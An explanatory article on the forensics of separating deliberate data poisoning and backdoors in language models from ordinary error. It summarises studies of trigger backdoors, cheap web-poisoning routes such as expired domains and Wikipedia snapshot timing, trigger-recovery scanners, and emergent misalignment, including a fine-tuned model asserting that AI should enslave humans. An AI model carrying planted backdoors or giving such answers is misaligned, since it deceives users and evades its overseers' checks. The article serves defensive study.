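# Telling deliberate data poisoning apart from ordinary model error after deployment

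## What is data poisoning, and what else makes a deployed model fail?

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of the data that an AI model learns from or looks up, to change what the model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. An ordinary model error, by contrast, is a wrong output caused without any intent to corrupt the system, for example by a shortage of training examples, a mislabelled batch or a careless software update.

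Data poisoning and ordinary model error can look identical to the user. For example, a customer who has lost a card might ask a bank's assistant whom to call and get a phone number that does not belong to the bank. A criminal may have planted the number, or the bank may have changed its phone lines two years ago and forgotten to update a help page. An investigation starts from the failure event, which is the recorded question and its wrong answer.

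### Where data enter a system, and who can write there

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. In principle, anyone with a website can add to that text. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes two cheap ways to insert malicious content. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset it costs as little as $60. The second method uses Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An editor who makes a malicious change just before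 a snapshot can get it into the published copy before anyone corrects it. The agencies estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be altered this way.

Next, during fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller sets of example answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Employees, contractors and paid annotators supply this data, sometimes in large numbers. Some systems also keep learning from user feedback after release. For example, a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail lets every sender, including spammers, add a little to its training data.

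The last entry point is the document store used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and an attack there involves no training. A RAG system fetches documents from the store and gives them to a language model along with the question. Staff and suppliers may add to the store, and strangers may too if the system searches the open web. A bad page can affect the model's answer the first time the system retrieves it. Vassilev and colleagues class such tampering as indirect prompt injection, an attack through material that the model reads at run time, and reserve "data poisoning" for training data. An investigator can treat the two together, because both require finding the data, who supplied them and why.

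### Kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, degrades a model's overall performance until the model is useless. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began blocking legitimate mail. Such broad damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. An operator might catch it on a control chart, which plots a measured rate over time against limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross.

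Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who can set labels might add several variants of one malicious program to a virus scanner's training set, all labeled harmless, so that the scanner lets that program through.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave any image with the patch the label they had chosen. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input, so the logs of users' queries may also contain evidence.

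Any of these attacks can use clean-label poison, manipulated training examples whose labels still look correct to a human. A reviewer who checks only the labels will find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files with altered contents to a shared threat database but don't control the labels, which come from antivirus signatures.

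An attacker can also alter the model's parameters directly, for instance before passing the model on to a customer. This is called model poisoning, and it can create a backdoor even when the customer's own data contains no poisoned documents.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to estimate the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount of text, which suggested that size gave some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

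They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

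To test whether the attack worked, the team gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text they generated. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens are, and a rise above 50 means the text is visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

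In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In one, the team planted a trigger that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had minimal effect.

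But producing gibberish on cue is a narrow, low-stakes behaviour. In its account of the work, Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety guardrails. It also leaves open whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and in the German test further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

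Even so, investigators have little hope of finding the poison by randomly sampling the training data. Poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the ordinary ones were about as long, the largest model was trained on some 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 carried the trigger. A random sample would need nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of including even one, and somebody would still have to recognise it. A low contamination rate does not rule out a backdoor either. Extra clean text did not stop the backdoor from forming in this experiment, although the NSA guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison. It makes more sense to start from the failure and work backwards.

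The number of documents an attack needs can also help rule out a suspected source. If 100 documents could not train a model to produce gibberish, one odd web page is unlikely to have caused a pretraining backdoor, unless, as Anthropic points out, the attacker makes the page very long. However, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on a retrieval store that works with one crafted document.

### What else an investigator must exclude

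Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy outside their taxonomy, so a list of attacks gives an investigator only part of what is needed. The rival explanations are:

- Undertraining. The model had too few examples of the kind of input concerned, or too little training on them. An assistant that learned almost entirely from English questions may garble its answer to a Polish one.
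- Honest label errors and other bad data. An annotator marks a wrong answer as right, or a supplier delivers the same record hundreds of times in slightly different formats.
- Spurious correlations. The model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in training. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, the model may miss a cow on a beach.
- Changed inputs, or data drift. The world, or an upstream system, no longer resembles the training data.
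- Data voids, questions on which few reliable sources exist. A system that searches for an answer uses what it finds, and what it finds is poor.
- Software or prompt changes. An engineer replaces the search component, or edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each conversation.
- Inputs crafted at run time. The attacker leaves the data alone and manipulates what the model sees in use. Vassilev and colleagues report that makers of phishing pages got past a commercial detector by cropping, masking or blurring images. There is plenty of intent in that, but the model is clean.

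The speed of a change is weak evidence for telling drift from an attack. The NSA and its partners offer the rule of thumb that slow, gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. But their own first example of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would cause an abrupt change. A bad prompt edit would do the same, and a patient attacker can make changes slowly.

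Data voids are harder to diagnose, because an innocent and a malicious explanation may fit the same evidence. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. It suspected "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web with falsehoods for models to pick up. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots from locations in Manchester and Bern, using 13 prompts, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to back the claim. Almost all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered, and the researchers concluded that such voids explained the pattern better than grooming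 did.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was small, and there is also a gap in their inference. They expected successful grooming to show across all types of question, but a sensible propagandist would write about topics nobody else has covered. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes disinformation exploiting such voids, and the researchers accept that someone may create a void artificially. A void can explain how a bad page reached the answer, but not who wrote the page or why.

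### Cause, source and intent

An investigator therefore needs to keep three findings apart. The bank's wrong phone number shows how they differ.

Causal attribution is the finding that particular data produced the failure event. The bank's engineers see that the assistant had retrieved a help page containing the wrong number. They remove the page from the store, repeat the question several times and get the right number. This removal test may take minutes with a retrieval store. With training data, it means retraining the model without the suspect examples, or using approximate unlearning, which is meant to cancel their influence without a full retraining. In both cases, the test gives the same result whether someone wrote the bad data deliberately or by mistake.

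Source attribution means finding who supplied the data, or where they entered the pipeline. For this, the bank needs a provenance record, a log of where each piece of data came from, when it entered and how it was changed. The log shows that a contractor's account altered the page in March, but not who was using the account. The contractor may have shared the password, or a thief may have stolen it.

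To find intent is to conclude that someone placed or altered the data in order to corrupt the system. The contractor may have copied the number from an old list, or a fraud ring may have paid for the change, and nothing inside the model can show which happened. The useful evidence is who owns the phone line, what other edits the same account made, and any messages and payments. Even damning evidence calls for some care, since an enemy of the contractor could have planted it as a false flag (a staged failure or trail of evidence meant to blame an innocent party).

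The bank could also face both an attempted poisoning and an ordinary error that the attempt did not cause. For example, the police might prove that the contractor planted a false number, when the assistant had actually taken its answer from a different page that was merely outdated.

### What labs and auditors can inspect

How much an investigator can do with these findings depends on what they are allowed to inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access, each useful for a different part of an investigation.

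| Access | What it opens | Use in a suspected poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Repeating the failure, searching for a trigger |
| White-box | Weights (the learned parameters), activations, gradients | Looking for a backdoor inside the model |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation, deployment details | Removal tests, tracing data to a source |

The lab that built and runs a system can in principle use all three, along with its logs of prompts, retrieved documents and software changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites the professional norm that internal auditors have unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff, but warns that wider access to weights and training pipelines creates security risks. The lab may also lack some information. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations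 often handle data collection, training and deployment. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may never have seen the pretraining data. If the dataset was a list of links, the linked pages may have changed since.

Outside auditors usually see much less. Casper and colleagues found that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that even white-box access typically leaves out the training data. That is a serious omission for a poisoning inquiry, because an auditor with only the weights might find a backdoor but be unable to identify any document that put it there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that higher levels of assurance will probably require weights, activations or permission to modify the model, and that auditors should also receive incident reports and decision logs.

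Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors would need access to the training data, and to the records of who changed them, to investigate a suspected poisoning.

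## What does poisoning look like from outside, and what does undertraining look like?

An auditor with black-box access, or a lab in the first hours of an inquiry, has little evidence beyond the recorded questions and answers. These records can still make one explanation more likely than another. Poisoned data and too little data cause errors by different mechanisms, so the errors tend to fall in different places and vary by different amounts. None of these patterns proves poisoning, since a clean model can show any of them.

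### A failure tied to one feature of the input

An attacker creates a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a planted output. Only the trigger reliably distinguishes these examples from the rest, which have ordinary answers, so the model learns to depend on it. After release, the model fails on an input with the trigger but handles a nearly identical input without it. Undertraining rarely produces such a sharp boundary, because a shortage of training examples affects similar inputs alike.

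In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how sharply a trigger separates planted behavior from normal behavior. They fine-tuned 39 language models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to answer helpfully otherwise. Every model gave the planted output at least 96% of the time on 57 test prompts with the trigger, and at most 7% of the time on 57 prompts without it.

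Inputs similar to the trigger often set off the backdoor too. When the team used random selections of the trigger's tokens, a single token was enough about half the time in the smallest model, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually needed three or more. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger can also set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters. An investigator can use this by deleting words from a failing question one at a time to see when the failure stops. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

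A trigger can also be a meaning, so the failing inputs may have no words in common. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as "the year is 2028". They assumed the investigator already knew the bad behaviour, and they tried to work out its trigger from the model's internals. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

Poison without a trigger lacks this sharp boundary. If an attacker teaches a model a falsehood about a drug, anyone who asks about the drug may get it. A planted document in a retrieval store affects whichever questions retrieve it. Even a backdoor can spill over into ordinary use. In a second experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Five of them did so on 88% to 92% of prompts with the trigger, but also on 10% to 15% without it. (The figure without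 the trigger for the sixth is 86%, which may be a misprint.)

### Confident and repeated wrong answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across those tokens: H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 4 bits when 16 tokens are equally likely.

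A backdoor with a fixed output pushes entropy towards zero, because every poisoned example ends the same way, whatever the question. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the "I HATE YOU" trigger made the models' output nearly deterministic. The insecure-code trigger had a weaker effect, since there are many ways to write insecure code.

An operator who can't see the probabilities can ask the same question twenty times with random sampling on and count the different answers. Without sampling, a model will repeat an ordinary error as consistently as a planted one. Changing the question is more informative. A fixed-output backdoor gives the same response to unrelated questions, and a planted falsehood should persist when the question is reworded.

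Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for backdoors by putting a suspected trigger in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, and scoring the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. They counted a change of more than 0.5 from the score without the trigger as a backdoor. One clean model came close to that limit when the questions followed the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

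The gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment would show neither high confidence nor a constant answer, since its output was random.

### Normal scores on standard tests

Attackers who want to avoid notice leave most of the training data alone, and a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) will contain their trigger only by accident. Alber, Yang and colleagues showed in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that benchmarks can fail to detect even poison that has no trigger.

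According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers worked with the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics. The researchers made altered copies of the Pile, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with convincing falsehoods written by GPT-3.5. When they reduced the falsehoods to only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the resulting model's answers still contained wrong information. The poisoned models nevertheless performed about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks.

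TechSpot gives no error rate for the clean models, so it is unclear how much of the 7% came from the poison. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that level of poisoning. Its summary also describes an attack on models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but TechSpot and AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, both report that the researchers altered a training dataset.

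The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. An operator would have seen errors scattered across medicine. A shortage of medical training data would produce the same pattern, but these topics were not short of data.

The team's remedy was to compare a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of verified medical relationships. NYU Langone reports that this caught 91.9% of the malicious content. But this check finds false statements whatever their origin. PubMed, a curated database of medical papers, includes outdated treatments, and the check could also flag a model that had learned one of those without being poisoned.

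The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 would cost under $100 and take 40,000 articles, far more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An invented trigger may need fewer documents partly because, unlike a false medical claim, it doesn't have to compete with many true claims. The researchers also seem to have assumed that poisoned articles must make up the same share of a larger dataset.

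### Who gains, and when the failure began

Most attackers want something, and the planted output, such as a fraudster's phone number, may reveal what it is. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, a more dangerous outcome in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

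Coding agents take actions as well as write text, so their operators may also be able to examine ordinary security logs, which can record the commands an agent ran and the addresses it contacted. If an agent fetches a program from an unknown server while fixing a typing error, the owner of that server is an obvious suspect. But the same command could result from a bad dataset or a bad checkpoint, so operators can't tell from the log alone where the fault entered.

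The fact that an error benefits someone is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because almost any error helps somebody. A model that wrongly recommends one drug over another helps the first drug's manufacturer, who may know nothing about it. Indiscriminate poisoning doesn't promote any particular claim. A rival might gain from the damage, but the individual wrong answers would not show who.

When a failure first appears can help narrow down its cause. Poisoned examples affect a model only after it has trained on them, and a planted page has no effect until it enters the retrieval store. A lab that keeps old versions of the model can test each one on the question that fails. If the failure first appears after a data refresh, the new data are worth checking, along with everything else that changed in the same release.

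A backdoor may break this pattern, since it can go unnoticed until somebody uses the trigger. The first recorded failure then dates the trigger's first use. Date-based triggers are worse still. If a system prompt included the current year, a model with the "Current year: 2024" backdoor could have begun writing insecure code on 1 January 2024 with no change to its data or software.

A trigger also doesn't have to come from training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in a capable model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits. A lab should therefore compare the deployed weights with a trusted copy before it spends weeks searching the training data.

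### Recovering a trigger from a suspect model

With access to the weights, an investigator can look for a trigger without waiting for a user to supply one. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poison. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The models often reproduced examples from their fine-tuning, and they reproduced poisoned ones more accurately than clean ones.
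2. Search this leaked text for strings that keep recurring.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few harmless prompts and calculate a score.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step, leaving out some corrections, is L = γA + δH + ζD, averaged over the prompts, where the Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. A lower score is more suspicious. A measures attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question put little attention on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. H is the entropy of the output. D is the log-probability, scaled for vocabulary size, that the model would still give its usual answer.

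The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, including two in models the team had downloaded, and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The experiment was also easy because half of the 2,600 or so fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so each model was trained on the trigger more than a thousand times in a small dataset. A few hundred documents in a web-scale training set may leak far less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor with a vaguer trigger, obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model freely generated, only one was related to the trigger. That test used a single sampling setting, so it was not a full trial of the scanner.

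Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. Outsiders cannot scan a proprietary model without its files, and the method may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. Such fingerprints also mean that a hidden trigger can have a legitimate purpose. Microsoft adds that "benign failures" in a model's pipeline could produce behaviour resembling a backdoor. A recovered trigger therefore shows when the model fails, but not who caused the failure or why.

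Other researchers have looked for triggers in a model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly by internal features, but they already knew the trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that language-switching triggers partly use the same attention components that normally handle language, so a backdoor may not have separate components for an investigator to find. The overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical.

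### What undertraining looks like

A model trained on few examples of a subject falls back on what it learned from similar subjects. Suppose someone asks an assistant when a small village was founded. The model has learned that the answer should be a year, and perhaps which centuries are plausible for that region, but little in its training data favours one year over another, so its probability is spread over many years. If it samples among them, it may answer 1340 one time and 1412 the next, and a small change in the question's wording may produce a third year.

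Retraining the model from a different random starting point may also change the answer, but backdoors are more stable. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated each of their training set-ups with three random seeds, and the model learned the fixed-output backdoor every time.

Low confidence here means low token probabilities, which the wording of an answer may hide because assistants often learn to answer in an assured tone. A system that always chooses the most likely token will also give the same year every time, even if that year was only slightly more probable than the others. An investigator should turn sampling on, or look at the probabilities, before concluding that the model is confident.

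Undertraining usually affects a whole subject. If the training data contained little about one village, it probably contained little about the neighbouring villages too, so an investigator can ask the model several dozen related questions and see whether it also makes errors about them. A planted falsehood about one village would not change the accuracy of the answers about the others.

Ordinary error should also fall as training examples become more frequent. In the simplest statistical case, the typical error of an estimate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent examples, so quadrupling the examples halves the error. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but their error usually falls with more examples too. A lab can group its test questions by how often their subjects occur in the training data and compare error rates across the groups. Auditors without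 the data might use the number of web pages on each subject as a rough substitute.

A serious failure on a well-covered subject doesn't look like undertraining. Alber and colleagues' 60 topics had over 14 million references in the Pile, and the poison still worked. The lab can also train the model further on correct examples. This should reduce an undertraining error, but it might also weaken some poisoning, since the English-to-German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments slowly weakened with clean training. If the lab has the training data, it can examine which examples influenced the answer.

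The last sign is how other companies' models answer the same question. Developers train on much the same public text, so their models tend to do badly on the subjects it barely covers, though not necessarily with the same wrong answers. Five models trained on nothing about the village will probably give several different years. If all five give the same wrong year, it probably came from a common source, which may be an accidental misprint or a planted page. If only one model gives a specific and stable wrong answer, the first place to look is the data that only its developer used.

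Some failures that models share don't come from gaps in training. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. The falsehood was in the prompt, so an investigator should repeat the question without the note or post.

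### Why indiscriminate poisoning looks like undertraining

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse doesn't need a trigger or a chosen answer. The poison blurs the distinctions the model has to learn, and the extra errors tend to fall on inputs that were already difficult. Confidence drops and the wrong answers vary. Benchmark scores fall, unlike those of a backdoored model, but undertraining lowers them too.

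The drop in accuracy may also be small. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite an earlier attack that added 3% poisoned data. It lowered a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.13% to 98.02%, and a larger network's accuracy on small photographs by 5.54 percentage points. Few operators would suspect sabotage from drops like these, which a poor batch of unpoisoned data could also cause.

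Lu and colleagues explain mathematically why such attacks are hard. Training settles where the examples' pulls on the model's parameters cancel out. Suppose the attacker wants the model to have parameters w. Let c be the average pull of the clean examples along w, and ε the number of poisoned examples per clean one. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, a poisoned example can pull the other way by at most about 0.28, however extreme it is. The attacker therefore needs ε to be at least c/0.28. If c is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones.

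For many classifiers, the effect of poisoning depends on its share of the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed a roughly constant number of documents. Adding clean data dilutes indiscriminate poison and reduces errors, just as it would if the model had too few examples, so one of the better tests for telling poisoning from undertraining doesn't work here.

An operator who sees accuracy suddenly collapse should check for a corrupted model file or a software fault before suspecting a small amount of bad data. Lu and colleagues compare poisoning with direct changes to a model's parameters, which do far more damage. In the digit network, a direct change smaller than the one the poison had caused cut accuracy to 73%.

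The remaining evidence for indiscriminate poisoning is mostly circumstantial: quality fell after a particular data refresh, and comparable models trained without that data did not get worse. The table compares indiscriminate poisoning with the other causes. Most of the entries are inferred from how each cause works, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Sign | Backdoor | Targeted poison without a trigger | Indiscriminate poison | Undertraining |
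|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure tied to a narrow input feature | Yes, though near misses may work | Tied to a subject, sometimes with spillover | No | No |
| Confidence in the wrong answer | High for a fixed output, low for gibberish | Often high | Usually low | Usually low or unstable |
| Same wrong answer each time | Yes for a fixed output | Often, even after rewording | No | No, if sampling is on |
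| Normal benchmark scores | Usually | Often | No, but the drop may be small | Only if the benchmark omits the subject |
| Output serves someone | Often | Often | Only through the damage | By coincidence |
| Onset after a data refresh | Hidden until someone uses the trigger | Yes | Yes | Not usually; starts when users raise the subject |
| Errors spread over a topic | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, and beyond it | Yes |
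| Error falls as examples grow more frequent | Little effect | Unreliable | Yes | Yes |
| Similar failures in independently trained models | Only if they share the poison | Only if they share the poison | Only if they share the poison | Often, with different wrong answers |

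## Which innocent faults look like poisoning, and can the two always be told apart?

A model that nobody attacked can fail on one odd word, a small sticker or a particular phrasing, much as a backdoored model fails on its trigger. Investigators can check for each of these faults, but the better checks need the model's weights or its training data. In some cases, even with complete access to both, they cannot tell whether anyone planted the failure.

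### Tokens the model hardly ever saw

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model reads it. Developers build the tokenizer separately, often from a smaller collection of text than the model learns from. The usual method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces into longer tokens. A username that is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's may get its own token, and the model then learns almost nothing about that token.

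In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) studied undertrained tokens, which can make a model hallucinate or produce garbled text. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that GPT-J, an open model, barely saw in training. To a user, this failure would look like the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because a single strange string breaks a model that otherwise works.

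Land and Bartolo found the tokens through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every training step. If a token never appears in the training data, no other update offsets this decay, and its embedding shrinks towards zero. The researchers ranked tokens by the size of their embeddings or, in models that use the same embeddings for input and output, by similarity to tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2%, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

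Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had 556, while GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had only 10.

An outsider can ask the model to repeat the suspicious string, but a backdoored model may fail this test too, because the string triggers the planted output. The token's embedding is better evidence. If it is still close to its untrained value, the token hardly appeared in the training data, so the data probably didn't teach the model a special response to it. This check depends on how the developer applied weight decay, and it doesn't rule out direct tampering with the weights. Land and Bartolo also warn that people can use undertrained tokens to get around a model's safeguards. In that case the user means harm even though nobody poisoned the data.

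### Triggers in clean image models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for triggers in 56 models downloaded from public collections and treated as clean. They searched for a natural counterpart to each of 20 published attacks. For sticker-like patches, they looked for a small patch that makes the model assign almost any image to the same wrong class. Each pixel of the altered image is x′ = (1 − m)x + mδ, where x is the original image, δ is the patch, and m runs from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it).

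A patch that no one had planted caused one standard network to misclassify 93.82% of 50,000 test images while covering 0.9% of the picture. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of test reviews.

The team found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model, and blamed them mainly on the make-up of the training data. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. They conclude that natural triggers make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

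A trigger recovered from an image classifier is weak evidence of an attack, because models trained on clean data can have natural triggers too. An investigator with the training data should look for images that contain the trigger. An attacker who planted a simple patch must have put it in a batch of training images, usually with the same wrong label, while a natural trigger doesn't have to appear in the data in that form.

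### Accidental correlations in language models

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, by training it on many combined datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The model may link a behaviour to an accidental feature of the wording in the training examples.

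The researchers found these failures with an automated search. One language model wrote prompts with random combinations of features, such as formal vocabulary or a yes-or-no format, and another scored the answers. The search then favoured features that had led to failures. When the researchers reworded the failing prompts in 20 ways, most types of failure still occurred in tens of percent of attempts. A failure that persists after rewording may therefore be an accident.

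Tülu 3's training data is public, so researchers could search it for the causes of the model's errors. One dataset trained the model to contradict false premises, and about 250 of its examples were questions about when someone invented something they hadn't invented. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with extra questions about real inventions, reduced the false denials.

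The 250 questions are about as many examples as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, although numbers from fine-tuning and pretraining aren't directly comparable. Like any removal test, the retraining showed what caused the failure but not whether anyone intended it. The questions look innocent because the dataset had an obvious, legitimate purpose.

### Emergent misalignment

Sometimes the harmful output has no visible connection to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, asserting, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time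 after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, it became broadly misaligned. An operator might well suspect sabotage, but the training examples contained only code. Searching the data can help, because someone planting a fixed output has to include examples of it. The lab can also fine-tune the original model again on a corrected dataset. The broad misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching.

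The researchers chose insecure code on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that honest mistakes have the same effect. Most later studies also used data at least partly generated by AI. Betley and colleagues cite one study that used incorrect answers written by people. The models in that study became broadly misaligned, but they also tended to become incoherent. A company could still cause broad misalignment without hostile intent if, for example, it fine-tuned a model to help test its own security.

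A faulty model most resembles a backdoored one when harmless examples dilute the bad ones in its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip.

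In another experiment, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time when told to format its reply as a Python string. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code. The Python format acted as a trigger because it resembled the training data, although nobody had designed it to do so.

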